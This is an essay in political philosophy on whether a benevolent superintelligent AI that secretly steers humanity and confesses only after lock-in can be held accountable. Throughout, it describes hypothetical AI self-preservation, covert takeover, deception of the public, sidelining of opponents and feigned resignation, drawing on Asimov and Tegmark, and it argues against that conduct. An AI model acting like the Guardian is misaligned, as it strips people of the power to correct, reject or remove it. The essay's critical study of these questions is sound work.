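# Whether an AI that ruled in secret can be held to account after it is too late to undo its rule

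## Secret rule by a benevolent AI, and the argument against late disclosure

In political theory, guardianship is the idea that those who know best should rule. Writing on artificial intelligence has applied this idea to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human or human institution. Suppose such an AI, the Guardian, steers human affairs toward what it believes is good for humanity. It hides this from the people whose collective choices it steers (covert rule) and tells them only when they can no longer undo or refuse the main effects (late disclosure). It then asks them to judge it. Can their judgment hold the Guardian to account, or does it come too late to be more than an opinion?

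No such Guardian exists. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, tests superintelligent authority against several theories of government, but treats it as a possible future case and does not claim that any version is feasible or desirable. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job, because the problems of interest are those that remain even when it does. This section makes a similar assumption, that the Guardian means well and mostly succeeds.

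### Asimov's Machines and Tegmark's protector god

Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) ends with the story "The Evitable Conflict". Four giant computers, the Machines, run the economy of a united Earth, one for each Region. Everybody knows this, and most people like it because war and unemployment have ended. Then small faults appear. World Steel overproduces, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule, and a hydroponics plant in Tientsin lays people off. Stephen Byerley, the Co-ordinator who heads the world government, has a Machine given its own steel decision and the overproduction that followed, and asks it to explain the discrepancy. It replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

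Byerley blames the Society for Humanity, an anti-Machine group whose members keep appearing wherever something has gone wrong, and he plans to outlaw it. Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist he consults, tells him that the members are the targets of the trouble, not its cause. The Machines know who disobeys them and allow for it in their next answers. They have also been removing their opponents, as gently as they can, from any post where they could do damage. One man loses his factory and becomes an engineer, on lower pay, in the plant that put it out of business. According to Calvin, the Machines protect themselves because their destruction would harm humanity, and they keep this secret because knowing it would hurt people's pride. She predicts that they will block any move Byerley makes against the Society.

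Byerley learns the truth, or what Calvin says is only her guess at it, but he can't act on it even though he holds the highest office on Earth. The Machines never confess. Calvin later tells the story to a reporter whose press service has a potential audience of three billion, so the public may eventually learn of it, but the book ends before anyone reacts.

When Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future, Calvin answers that it never had one, because climate, war and economic forces nobody understood had always decided things. Her point about control is hard to dismiss, but it is a much weaker defence of the Machines on accountability. Unlike a drought, the Machines could have answered Byerley's question and, if Calvin is right, chose not to.

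Asimov's public knows that the Machines exist. Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes a "protector god", an AI that hides so well that many people doubt it exists. It watches everything and intervenes through nudges too small to notice. Tegmark suggests that, had it existed in the 1930s, it might have given Hitler a fatal stroke. It could also avert an accidental nuclear war in a way that looked like luck, or give people ideas for useful inventions while they sleep. It hides because people are happier when they feel in control of their own destiny. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a Future of Life Institute summary of the book's twelve futures, lists the protector god alongside a "benevolent dictator" that rules openly, with most people's approval.

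Tegmark acknowledges that an AI ruling in secret must let some preventable suffering happen, because a perfect record would give it away. The British codebreakers in the film *The Imitation Game* let some convoys sink for the same reason. The AI must also withhold most of its technology, and it may hold back human science to keep its lead. Any later confession should include all of this. People would then be judging the Guardian for the harms it allowed in order to stay hidden as well as for the good it did, and they would be doing so just as they lost the feeling of control that its secrecy was meant to protect.

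### Publicity, esoteric morality and a tempting compromise

The classic objection to secret policy is the publicity principle, which Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795. It holds that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its "maxim", the policy behind it, is incompatible with being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Publicity* (2005) stresses that the test is hypothetical, so nobody has to publish anything, and negative, so a policy that passes may still be unjust. The test also need not forbid ordinary secrets. Police have to keep the date of a raid secret, but they can announce that they carry out surprise raids. Covert rule seems clearly to fail the test at the outset, because people who learned that an AI was steering their choices would try to stop it. The philosopher David Luban has suggested that such a failure counts against a policy only when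 the people who would frustrate it have morally respectable grounds. This refinement gives the Guardian little help, since the wish to govern oneself is among the most respectable grounds in politics.

Esoteric morality is the contrary view, that some acts are right only if they stay secret. Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (1874), reached it by asking when a utilitarian, who judges acts by their effect on general happiness, should allow exceptions to accepted moral rules. He concluded that it may be right to do discreetly "what it would be wrong to do in the face of the world". For example, a few well-chosen lies might do good, but if everyone agreed that such lies were legitimate, people would become less reluctant to lie. He added that utilitarians should keep this doctrine itself quiet. Bernard Williams mocked the position as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residence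 of a colonial governor. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, arguing that his view follows from judging acts by their results. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, argues that demanding that a moral theory be fit for general acceptance begs the question.

Eggleston's subject is what makes a moral theory acceptable, and a theory may be true even if most people ought not to believe it. But even if these defences succeed completely, a Guardian that acts on such a theory without consulting the billions of people it rules might be doing the right thing and still owe them an account of it.

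Late disclosure seems to satisfy both camps. The Guardian keeps quiet while openness would wreck the project, as Sidgwick would allow, and publishes everything afterwards, as Kant would appear to want. The idea has respectable precedents. States declassify old files, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions deferred release as one way to accommodate both openness and secrecy. Dorota Mokrosinska notes in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that some legal theorists would have the public judge officials afterwards if they broke the law in an emergency.

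But a voter in a democracy who reads declassified files can still help vote the government out. When people no longer have that power, the timing of the disclosure starts to look suspicious, as Kant's own example shows. Kant thought that a head of state with irresistible power could openly threaten rebels with death, because announcing the threat would not harm him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out the awkward consequence that the stronger a despot is, the more policies will pass Kant's test. The Guardian's policy therefore fails in the first year, when people could have stopped it, and passes once they cannot, although it has not improved. One can avoid this result by reading Kant as asking what an ideally rational public would accept. On that reading, though, the date of the announcement makes no difference, so the Guardian gains nothing by having waited.

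The Guardian's best reply is that secrecy was necessary because humanity was in danger and openness would have been fatal. Defenders of the secrecy around the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, have made the same kind of argument. Mokrosinska, on the Blog of the APA, doubts that any rule can limit its use. If a grave enough threat permits secrecy, then each new and unforeseen threat is a reason to reconsider how grave a threat must be, and the limit no longer holds. This worry is greater when the ruler itself assesses the threats, sets the limit and reports to nobody until the end.

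### The argument in three premises

The case against late disclosure can be put like this:

1. A ruler is accountable to the public only if the public can sanction it (make it bear a cost for what it did), reverse its decisions, or reject it (end its authority from now on).
2. After lock-in or dependence, the public can do none of these.
3. Disclosure supplies information, not power.

So late disclosure does not make the ruler accountable.

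Lock-in here means institutional lock-in, where people can no longer change the arrangements that govern them. Dependence means they could remove the ruler but would suffer ruinous losses if they did.

Premise 1 requires less than it may seem to, because any one of the three powers satisfies it. Someone could still reject it by holding that answerability, the duty to inform those affected and give them reasons, is enough for accountability. Rost uses a scheme from the scholar Mark Bovens, whose three components are transparency, answerability and the possibility of sanctions. Under that scheme, a Guardian that confesses late has provided transparency and perhaps answerability.

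The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is a claim about circumstances and could be false of a particular Guardian. Disclosure is late, by definition, when people can no longer undo or refuse the main effects of the Guardian's rule. They might still be able to punish it, because a Guardian could reveal itself very late and still care about something that people control. The premise is also less secure for dependence than for lock-in, since people who would starve if they switched off the ruler still have some power over it. For them, "can" has to mean "can without unbearable harm".

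In ordinary politics, information often topples governments where courts and elections already stand ready and the public lacked only a reason to use them. These cases don't refute Premise 3, though they seem to at first. Byerley had both the information and an office, but by Calvin's account the Machines had already made the office useless against them. If a Guardian handed over a working off-switch when it confessed, the switch, rather than the confession, would make it accountable.

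Rost would say that premise 3 is too generous even about information. If an AI's reasoning exceeds human understanding, people can't assess it even when the AI publishes all of it. Its record is also hard to judge, because it has changed the world against which people would measure its results, and it can anticipate and shape the measures they use. Central bankers can be obscure, but a legislature can still question and replace them. Rost expects no such check to make up for the obscurity of a superintelligent ruler, because each check depends on overseers being able to evaluate what they oversee.

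Good results are evidence about how the Guardian used its power, but accountability concerns what others can do about that use. The premises therefore leave out how well the Guardian ruled, which will seem perverse to anyone who thinks results are what matter. Rost takes a related complaint from Philip Pettit and the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are dominated when a power can interfere with them at will, even if it never does. By that standard, a perfectly kind ruler still dominates people who have no effective way to contest what it does.

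### Why a late "yes" authorises nothing

The public might learn everything about the AI's secret rule and approve of it. A separate claim is that approval counts as authorisation only if the people giving it could have refused. After late disclosure they cannot refuse, so their approval authorises nothing, however sincere and well informed it is. Similarly, a patient who wakes to find that a surgeon has operated without asking may rightly be grateful, but her gratitude is not consent, because she can no longer refuse the operation.

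Gratitude still has some value, and Mokrosinska's essay for the Blog of the APA borrows a term for it from the philosopher David Owen. An act is vindicated when, all things considered, there is no reason to regret it despite its moral cost. Vindication does not justify the act retroactively, and the act remains a wrong that people are glad someone committed. A Guardian could hope for vindication. Owen's distinction is stricter than the refusal test in one respect, because it makes no exception for approval that people were free to withhold. Under the refusal test, such approval can ratify an unauthorised act after the fact, giving it the standing of an authorised one.

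The conclusion that the Guardian is unaccountable and the conclusion that its rule is unauthorised can each hold without the other. If people could not remove the Guardian or undo what it did, but could cut the electricity to a project it cares about as a penalty, they could sanction it, and the first argument would no longer show that it is unaccountable. Their approval would still not authorise its rule, because that rule would continue whatever they said. By contrast, a Guardian that announced itself before taking power, asked for a permanent mandate, and won a free vote that it could have lost would be authorised under the refusal test. But a century later, when nobody could punish it, reverse its decisions or remove it, it would be accountable to no one.

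So even if giving reasons is enough for accountability, it does not follow that the public's late approval authorises anything. Work on state secrecy also separates accountability from authorisation, though it connects them at one point. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) analyses political representation along two dimensions, the authority of representatives over citizens and the citizens' power to call them to account. The article is unusually favourable to secrecy, arguing that citizens authorise a power to make policy within limits they have set, and so need not know the content of each policy. Even so, it denies authority to the concealment involved in "deep" secrets, whose existence citizens are unaware of, because a restriction nobody has heard of cannot guide anybody's conduct. Tegmark's protector god is a deep secret throughout its rule.

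The same article makes accountability a necessary condition of a democratic state's authority. If that also holds for the Guardian, an unaccountable Guardian has no authority to go on ruling, whatever the public says. The point about refusal then matters mainly to those who think a ruler could have authority without accountability. Accountability does not require authority in turn, since people might regain the power to punish the Guardian without ever having authorised it to rule.

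## What accountability requires: giving reasons and facing consequences

Under Premise 1, accountability requires a power to sanction, reverse or reject. A defender of the Guardian can reply that giving reasons is enough. Scholars of government have long disagreed over the same question about ministers and civil servants.

In an often-quoted definition from 1999, the political scientist Andreas Schedler says that A is accountable to B when A has to inform B about what A has done or will do, justify it, and suffer punishment for misconduct. He adds that these three elements usually occur together but need not. They come in degrees, and he would still call something an act of accountability if one or two were missing.

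The Guardian's confession seems to count as an act of accountability, since it lacks only the punishment, but performing such an act is not enough to make a ruler accountable. A burglar who writes to a family to explain why he took their silver has also performed one, even though he has not been caught. Premise 1 concerns the lasting relation between a ruler and its public, and Schedler's own definition of that relation includes punishment.

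### A virtue and a mechanism

Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, thinks much of the confusion about accountability comes from using the word for two things. One is a virtue that people praise in officials, close to openness, fairness and responsiveness. Politicians like the word because it sounds good. Bovens cites a survey of bills before the US Congress between 2001 and 2006, which found the word in 50 to 70 titles in each two-year term, though most of those bills hardly mentioned it again. The other is a mechanism, a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

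Once a Guardian stops hiding, it could do well on accountability as a virtue by patiently answering every question and changing course when people object. But its good character doesn't settle whether anyone can hold it to account, which is a question about accountability as a mechanism.

Bovens acknowledges that some scholars would drop consequences from the definition. He keeps them because without them he sees only "the non-committal provision of information". The forum need not penalise anyone, so long as it could. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", partly because ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public bodies, can be very effective at getting people redress even though in many countries they cannot impose formal penalties. The consequences he includes range from prison sentences to the discomfort of explaining oneself in front of television cameras.

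If discomfort counts as a consequence, then a Guardian that cares what people think of it could face one however late it confesses. Public disapproval would then be a sanction, which is consistent with premise 1 but casts doubt on premise 2, the claim that people have no such powers left. Whether a superintelligent ruler would feel such discomfort is a separate question.

Recent writing on AI has mostly adopted the definition that includes consequences. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) calls an agent accountable if a forum can request information about its actions, discuss that information with it, and sanction it. He writes that "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." He illustrates the definition with Magna Carta, the 1215 charter that limited the English king's powers. Under Clause 61, the barons elected twenty-five of their number to enforce the charter. Any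 four of these could bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, and if he ignored them, all twenty-five could use force.

He also adds a step that most accounts leave out. The AI is updated after the forum's sanction, because the purpose of the process is better behaviour in future, and rewards and punishments are only tools for getting it. This makes sense for a company that sells AI products and can fix the next release. But the Guardian's defender could argue that the sanction is unnecessary if the purpose is better behaviour and the Guardian will improve as soon as it hears a sound objection. Kun answers that understanding an AI's motives and actions does not correct the imbalance of power between the AI and the people it affects. A sanction can make an unwilling party take part and accept the verdict, but the Guardian is supposed to be willing already.

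Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, reach a similar view starting from the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They want a named person to own every consequential decision, with a written record made before anyone acts on it. But they acknowledge that naming a person achieves nothing if the record can't change anything. A record by itself provides answerability, and accountability begins only when the explanation can lead to consequences such as correction, repair, a change in the institution or, where warranted, a penalty.

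They also warn against logging a challenge after the decision, since the log then shows that somebody heard the dissent but not whether it could have changed the decision. The Guardian's archive would be worse, because it would contain no objections to covert rule from the people living under it, who didn't know there was anything to object to.

### Answers without penalties

Philp (2009), in *Delimiting Democratic Accountability*, criticizes theorists for expanding the concept of accountability to suit their models and principles. On his narrower definition, someone is accountable for a matter when some person or body can require them to give information about their conduct and to explain or justify it. Penalties may follow, but his definition does not include them.

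Waldron (2014), in *Accountability*, agrees with Philp and gives a good reason. An estate agent owes his client an account because it is her house and her money, even if she doesn't suspect him of anything and isn't thinking of firing him. In the same way, if officials are the people's agents, they owe the people an account of even their "wisest and most impeccable behaviour". Waldron also makes it the agent's job to be understood. An accountant has to explain the figures in terms his client can follow, if that is humanly possible, and can't just hand over a box of ledgers. A superintelligent ruler would find this standard demanding, and could not meet it by releasing a vast archive on the day of disclosure.

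Waldron supports the Guardian less than this suggests. He denies that a penalty has to be in prospect whenever somebody gives an account, but the account he describes enables the client to penalise the agent, replace him or end the arrangement if she sees fit. He does not describe a client who can never dismiss her estate agent.

Lindberg (2009), in *Accountability*, takes a position between Philp's and Bovens's. After counting well over a hundred subtypes and usages in the literature, he identifies five things they have in common: someone who gives the account, a domain it covers, someone who receives it, a right to demand information and reasons, and a right to sanction failures to inform or explain. Lindberg doesn't think the concept requires a power to punish the decisions themselves, though that power gives the forum extra leverage. Ombudsmen are again the example, since they typically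 can't penalise an agency for what it did but can go to court if it won't supply the information. Without even this limited sanction, Lindberg says, decision-makers hold themselves to account "only as much as they like".

### A harbour master, a town manager and an inquiry

A port town appoints a harbour master for life. Every month he has to answer the council's questions in public, and a court will fine him if he refuses. The council can't dismiss him, penalise him for a bad decision or overrule him. If he moves the fishing boats to a worse berth and gives a weak reason, the councillors can show that the reason is weak, but they can't do anything about the decision.

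This man is accountable by Philp's and Lindberg's definitions but not under premise 1, because he can be fined only for silence, not for how he runs the harbour. Neither verdict is absurd. The monthly questions have some value, because a man who knows he will have to defend a decision in front of his neighbours may well make a better one. Kun quotes Bovens on this effect, in which officials who expect a bad review adjust their policies beforehand. A Guardian that intended to confess one day might also govern with the confession in mind, but it would choose when to confess, and nobody would question it until then.

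In the next town the council can dismiss the manager by a simple vote, but no rule obliges her to explain anything. Premise 1 doesn't imply that she is accountable, because it only names powers that accountability requires, and having one of them may not be enough. If she keeps quiet about a budget shortfall, the councillors have to guess whether it was her fault, and they may dismiss a good manager or keep a bad one. In practice she would probably explain, because they can threaten to dismiss her if she doesn't. So a council that can dismiss people can usually get answers from them. But the harbour master's council can't gain the power to dismiss him by questioning him.

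Suppose a dam bursts and the government appoints an inquiry, which reads every document, questions the engineers, and finds that the water authority ignored warnings. Its findings aren't binding, but they can still end careers, because voters, courts and ministers hear about them and have the powers that the inquiry lacks. Papadopoulos, in *Understanding Accountability in Democratic Governance*, describes the news media in much the same way. Journalists can't formally punish a politician, but they can act as prosecutors who try to provoke a reaction from bodies that can. Voters can throw a government out but often know little about what it did, so voters and journalists can do together what neither could do alone. If no voter, court or minister had power over the water authority, the same people would go on running the dams, even though the inquiry's report was accurate.

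In a democracy, then, one body may have the information while another has the power, and they can cooperate. Under covert rule with late disclosure, people never have the information and the power at the same time. In the early years they may well have been able to stop the Guardian but didn't know it existed, and by the time they find out, they can no longer stop it.

### Does a benevolent ruler need consequences?

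All of this may seem unnecessary if the ruler already wants to do the right thing. Mansbridge (2005) argues in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins* that political scientists rely too much on threats. She proposes a "selection model" for cases where the representative already wants, for reasons of their own, much what the voters want, and the voters have good information about those reasons. In such cases, she argues, it is more efficient to choose the right person and leave them largely alone than to choose somebody worse and watch them constantly. She calls such a representative "gyroscopic" because they keep to a direction set from within.

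She adds that sanctions can do damage. In one experiment she cites, people solved three-dimensional puzzles over three sessions. Nobody was paid in the first. In the second, the experimenter paid one group for each puzzle they completed. In the third, the experimenter left the room, and the people who had been paid earlier did fewer puzzles than those who hadn't. Payment had apparently reduced their enjoyment of the puzzles. There is no particular reason to expect the same of a superintelligent AI, but her case for selection doesn't depend on this finding. In *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (2008), Mansbridge says the selection model works efficiently when agents face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor and must act flexibly. These conditions seem to fit the Guardian.

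This material gives the defender a serious objection to premise 1. People invented sanctions for rulers whose motives were bad or doubtful, but the Guardian's motives are, by hypothesis, good. Threatening it with sanctions would not improve those motives, and might do harm if overseers who understand less than the Guardian punished it for a wise decision.

Mansbridge would not accept this use of her model. In it, voters choose their representative and must be able to remove that person fairly easily. She also keeps a little monitoring and sanctioning to stop a system built on integrity from unravelling. The public did not choose the Guardian and cannot remove it. Still, the objection is about motives rather than elections, so showing that it goes beyond her model does not refute it.

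One reply is that good motives don't prevent mistakes. Mansbridge herself imagines officials who are perfectly public-spirited, without even a bias toward their own agency, and expects them to go wrong because they lack local knowledge. The defender will answer that a superintelligence would make fewer mistakes and would be glad to hear about them. That seems right for plain errors of fact. If a bridge is cracked, telling the Guardian is enough. Penalties can even hinder learning. Bovens reports that political accountability often degenerates into scapegoating and defensive routines, and that officials learn best when the process is fairly safe for everyone.

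The reply is stronger where the ruler and the public disagree about whether something was a mistake. Suppose the Guardian let some people die to keep its secret. It believes it weighed those deaths correctly, the families disagree, and no further fact will settle the matter. A ruler that corrects only the errors it admits is then the judge in its own case, however kind it is. The families lack a way to overrule it or end its authority, and punishing it might do nothing for them.

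Another reply is that consequences express the public's standing, meaning its right to a say in its own government. For Waldron, all kinds of accountability share the idea that nobody is a law unto himself, and that someone else assesses his conduct with authority. The defender might object that the estate agent owes an account because the client hired him, whereas nobody hired the Guardian. Lindberg's timeline of accountability does begin with the people transferring power to the official, which never happened here. But Papadopoulos thinks people can also demand an account because a decision affects them, and that their claim is stronger when they had no part in making it. It would be odd if a stranger who had secretly managed a family's money for thirty years were less accountable to them than an accountant they had hired.

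The stranger's success with the investments doesn't change what he owes either. Lindberg makes a similar point about political patrons, who hand out jobs and protection in return for loyalty. A patron may regularly give his clients what they need, but he isn't accountable to them if they can't demand information or check what he is doing.

Standing clearly supports a duty to answer. It supports consequences less directly, because that step also depends on a claim about authority. If a ruler may ignore every judgement the public makes, the public is only a petitioner hoping for a favourable reply. This won't persuade someone who thinks the less wise should be petitioners, because the disagreement is about self-government, and a definition of accountability won't resolve it.

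The hardest reply for the defender to answer is that the people living under the Guardian need evidence that it is benevolent, which a philosopher can simply stipulate. Mansbridge's 2008 version of the selection model requires a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty, and a ruler that has been in hiding has no reputation. What people know of its record comes from the Guardian itself. A selfish ruler skilled at presentation would also publish a flattering record, and would also wait until it could no longer be removed.

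The defender is right that behaving well when nobody could punish you shows more goodness than behaving well under threat, just as returning a lost wallet on an empty street shows more than returning it in front of a policeman. But this helps only people who can find out how the Guardian behaved, and the Guardian is the only witness. If it handed people a power over it that it could not take back, that would be evidence of another kind, because an impostor would have strong reasons not to do it. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply a similar test to AI companies. They say that an authority to stop a system is "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has ever used or tested it, and that the most informative figure is how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. None of the Guardian's decisions during its covert rule changed because the public knowingly challenged it.

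### What truth is worth without power

Late disclosure can be worth having even when it falls short of accountability. The usual example is truth commissions, official bodies that investigate the abuses of an earlier regime, often by hearing from victims and perpetrators in public. Bovens lists South Africa's among the processes meant, at least partly, to bring catharsis. They let victims air their grievances publicly, make perpetrators account for themselves, and create an opportunity for penitence, reparation and forgiveness.

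South Africa's commission, however, had power over the people who sought amnesty from it. It examined crimes committed under apartheid, the system of enforced racial segregation, after the government responsible had lost office. It could grant amnesty for politically motivated crimes to people who fully disclosed them, or refuse it and leave them open to prosecution. Many of those who testified therefore had an incentive to tell the truth. The Guardian, by contrast, would confess while still in office, to people who had no power to refuse it anything.

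A commission could still provide some of its benefits, the most basic of which is an end to deception. If someone told the factory owner in Asimov's story that the Machines had ruined him, he could at least stop blaming his own judgement or his competitors. Under covert rule, a whole population would hold mistaken beliefs like his, crediting statesmen with a peace they didn't make and attributing disasters to bad luck.

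A record would also let families learn how their relatives died and whether the Guardian could have prevented it, and it would let historians start again. How much they should rely on the record depends on what they can check against sources the Guardian did not control, and there may be few of these after long covert rule.

An apology, unusually, might be more credible because the ruler is safe from punishment. When a defendant apologises before sentencing, people suspect that he wants a lighter sentence, and nobody could suspect the Guardian of that. But a full apology normally includes some willingness to put things right. If the Guardian says it was wrong to take control of human affairs and then keeps control, it is like a thief who sincerely apologises for stealing a car but doesn't return it. The public may forgive it anyway, since forgiving someone does not require the ability to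 punish them, but whether forgiveness could authorise anything is a separate question.

Disclosure also helps people plan, even around things they can't change. A country that knew the Guardian would always prevent a nuclear war might spend less on shelters, and a scientist who knew it was suppressing a line of research might work on something else. People could also prepare for the next case. Bovens notes that when officials account for themselves in public, others in similar positions learn what to expect, and any humans or AIs who later considered ruling in secret could study this example.

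These benefits are real, but nearly all would have been larger if they had come earlier. The factory owner gains more from learning the truth at forty than at eighty, and gains nothing if he has died. The benefits give a Guardian that has hidden for a century good reason to confess now instead of never, but no reason to have waited.

### How strong premise 1 can be made

Under the original premise 1, the harbour master is not accountable, though Philp and Lindberg would say otherwise. Bovens, Kun, and Rosenbacke and colleagues support the original premise, but if we keep it, the Guardian's defender could object that the argument succeeds only because of how it defines accountability. It is safer to weaken the premise by adding another power to the list: a ruler is accountable to the public only if the public can sanction it, reverse its decisions, reject it, or at least compel it to explain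 itself.

Philp and Lindberg could accept this, because on both their definitions someone else must be able to require the account. Many late confessions would fail even the weaker test. A Guardian that explains itself because it wants to can stop when the questions become unwelcome. Even if it has a genuine duty to keep answering, only the Guardian enforces that duty. To reject the revised premise, the defender would have to say that a ruler can be accountable to people who cannot make it do anything, even talk, which would make accountability hard to distinguish from candour.

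If the argument uses the weaker premise, premise 2 must also establish that people cannot force the Guardian to answer. That will often be true, since whatever protects a ruler from dismissal is likely to protect it from being summoned to explain itself. But a Guardian might give people permanent means of reading its records and reasoning without its cooperation, while still making every decision itself. Its public would be in the same position as the harbour master's council, which can get an explanation every month but cannot move a boat. Philp could call that Guardian accountable and Bovens could not, but they would be disagreeing mainly about the meaning of "accountable".

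## Punishing, reversing or removing a superintelligent ruler

If the public can make the Guardian explain itself, it may then want to punish the Guardian, reverse what it did, or remove it. Voters and courts do all of these to human officials. Most people would probably think of punishment first, but it is the least suited to an AI.

### Can anyone punish an AI?

People who have been harmed tend to look for a culprit who deserves to suffer in return. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, cites evidence that people will punish those who break a group's norms even when it leaves them worse off, and that many who say they favour deterrence in practice punish according to blame. He expects robots to create a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. He doubts that a robot that injures somebody has the intentions, or the sensitivity to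 moral reasons, that blame requires. Its makers are often not to blame either, since a machine that learns for itself may do things they neither intended nor could have expected.

Danaher was thinking of self-driving cars and robot waiters, and his doubts are less convincing when applied to the Guardian. It hid for decades, knew that its secrecy was causing deaths, and can argue about whether they were justified. Some philosophers hold that no computer really intends anything, so they would say that even the Guardian can't be blamed. Most other people would probably blame it but struggle to find a way to punish it.

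Punishments work on people through their bodies, assets and feelings, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out, and an AI agent has none of these in the usual sense. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), if someone punishes an AI agent under one ID, a new instance can also commit the same crime under another.

But perhaps a penalty doesn't have to hurt. *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers a similar worry by defining agents through their goals, as things that behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs, without claiming that they want or fear anything. A penalty can still make such an agent less likely to achieve its goals. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests ways to do this, such as cutting an AI off from communication networks or forcing it to pay for its computing, and argues that an AI with property has something to lose and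 so can be deterred.

These measures might work on a trading program with a bank account. The Guardian's goal, however, is human welfare, so people can frustrate it only by making themselves worse off. A city could refuse the Guardian's medicines in protest, and the Guardian might care very much, but some of the city's residents would die. Like hunger strikers, they would have leverage only if the Guardian cared about them, and they would have to harm themselves to use it. The public has a usable sanction only if the Guardian also cares about something that people can damage without harming themselves.

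It is also unclear whether making the Guardian suffer would achieve anything. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, mentions people near Phoenix who threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. He thinks the feeling behind such attacks does not justify them. He borrows an argument from the philosopher Isaac Wiegman that anger evolved because punishing had useful results, so the feeling that offenders simply deserve to suffer is poor evidence that their suffering has any value apart from its results. Kraaijeveld applies this to cases where nobody is clearly to blame, but if the argument from evolution works, it should cover the guilty as well. The public would then lose little by being unable to take revenge on the Guardian, though it would still lose a way to influence what the Guardian does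 next.

Danaher also reports an experiment in which people blamed a delivery robot less when it explained what it was doing. He thinks the explanation should have made no difference, since it doesn't change whether the robot is responsible. The same bias might lead people to blame a Guardian less if it confesses fluently.

### Punishing the makers instead

People could punish the Guardian's makers, who, unlike the Guardian, can be imprisoned. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that restricting or disconnecting a machine is not like punishing a person, and that responsibility must therefore stay with the people and organisations that develop and use it. This is sensible for a delivery robot whose manufacturer can be found. After long covert rule, though, the makers may have been dead for a century, or the Guardian may protect them if they are alive. They may also not have known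 what they were building, in which case an engineer could go to prison for something the Guardian had hidden from her as well.

One could hold them responsible anyway, as armies sometimes hold commanders responsible for their troops. Danaher considers this for robotics companies and thinks it might work, partly because managers who knew the rule in advance would be more careful. But he warns of the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the Allies executed for war crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Danaher also worries that people who can't find a proper target will settle for a scapegoat. The Guardian could make a scapegoat easy to find, because it holds the records of who knew what.

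If a founder who deliberately built the Guardian to rule in secret is still alive, punishing her might be just. But it would not be a sanction on the Guardian, which would lose nothing and go on ruling as before. Her punishment would affect the Guardian only if it were fond of her, and then the public would be hurting one party to influence another, which is closer to taking a hostage than to holding a ruler to account.

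### Three kinds of undoing

When a court quashes a wrongful conviction, it undoes a decision. It can't undo the decision's effects, such as the ten years the prisoner spent in a cell, but it may award him money to make up for some of the loss.

Suppose the Guardian secretly tipped a referendum, and a valley became a reservoir. A later public might annul the vote, drain the valley, or pay the families who used to live there. Annulling the vote would be easy but, on its own, would change little beyond the historical record. Draining the valley would bring back the fields but not the village, whose people have spent thirty years elsewhere. Payment is the most practical remedy. Danaher thinks the law can fill most gaps in compensation for harm by robots, either with strict liability, which makes someone pay without proof of fault, or with public insurance funds. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*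 proposes that AI agents hold registered capital or insurance to cover such compensation.

Compensation does not reverse what the Guardian did, though, and how much power it gives the public depends on who can compel it. If a court can seize the money from the Guardian, the payment is a sanction. If the Guardian pays because it thinks it should, the payment is a gift to the families. If the money comes from a public insurance fund, the people the Guardian ruled are compensating one another.

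### Why rejection matters most

Suppose a general seizes a country, gives himself an immunity that no court can lift, and kills people. His citizens can't punish him or bring back the dead, but if they can vote him out and make him leave, they still decide who governs them next. The power to reject a ruler can survive because it doesn't depend on repairing the past or making the ruler suffer, which makes it useful against an AI that may be incapable of suffering.

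Punishment and reversal are also weaker when people can't reject the ruler. A ruler that can't lose office can accept penalties and carry on, as a rich driver does with parking fines. If a court annuls one of its decisions, the ruler can soon reach the same result by another route. Rejection is therefore the most important of the three powers for the argument against late disclosure, even though it does nothing for the dead and may do people more harm than they can bear.

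It is less clear what removing an AI would involve. A president has one body and can be seen leaving the building. Shutting down the Guardian would change nothing if a copy with the same goals took over. A ruler that had governed for a century without anyone noticing could also announce its resignation and keep ruling in secret. People would need a way to check that it had gone without relying on its word.

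### A power or a permission

Suppose the Guardian reveals itself and the public votes on whether it should stay. The public has the power to remove the Guardian only if a vote against it would take effect even if the Guardian objected. If the result depends on the Guardian's consent, the public has only permission to remove it, though this can look the same as power for as long as the Guardian is willing.

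Republican political philosophy objects to a power to interfere at will, even if nobody uses it. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the example of an employer who could fire you for speaking out at election time but lets you say what you like, so that you speak only with the employer's permission. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit traced the idea to the Romans, who illustrated it with a slave whose kind master lets him do as he pleases, but who is still not free because he has a master.

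People can also be dominated without knowing it. Pettit says that someone who learns only afterwards that another person had this power over them will recognise that they were badly placed at the time. Everyone to whom the Guardian confesses is in this position. They would also learn that the Guardian had interfered with them, not just held power over them. Pettit counts deceiving people about their options, or manipulating how they see those options, as interference, and covert rule does this all the time.

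*Digital Domination* (2025) quotes a 1996 definition by Pettit, in which the dominator can interfere "with impunity and at will". Impunity means freedom from punishment, so the Guardian would dominate people less if they could punish it for interfering, even if they couldn't remove it.

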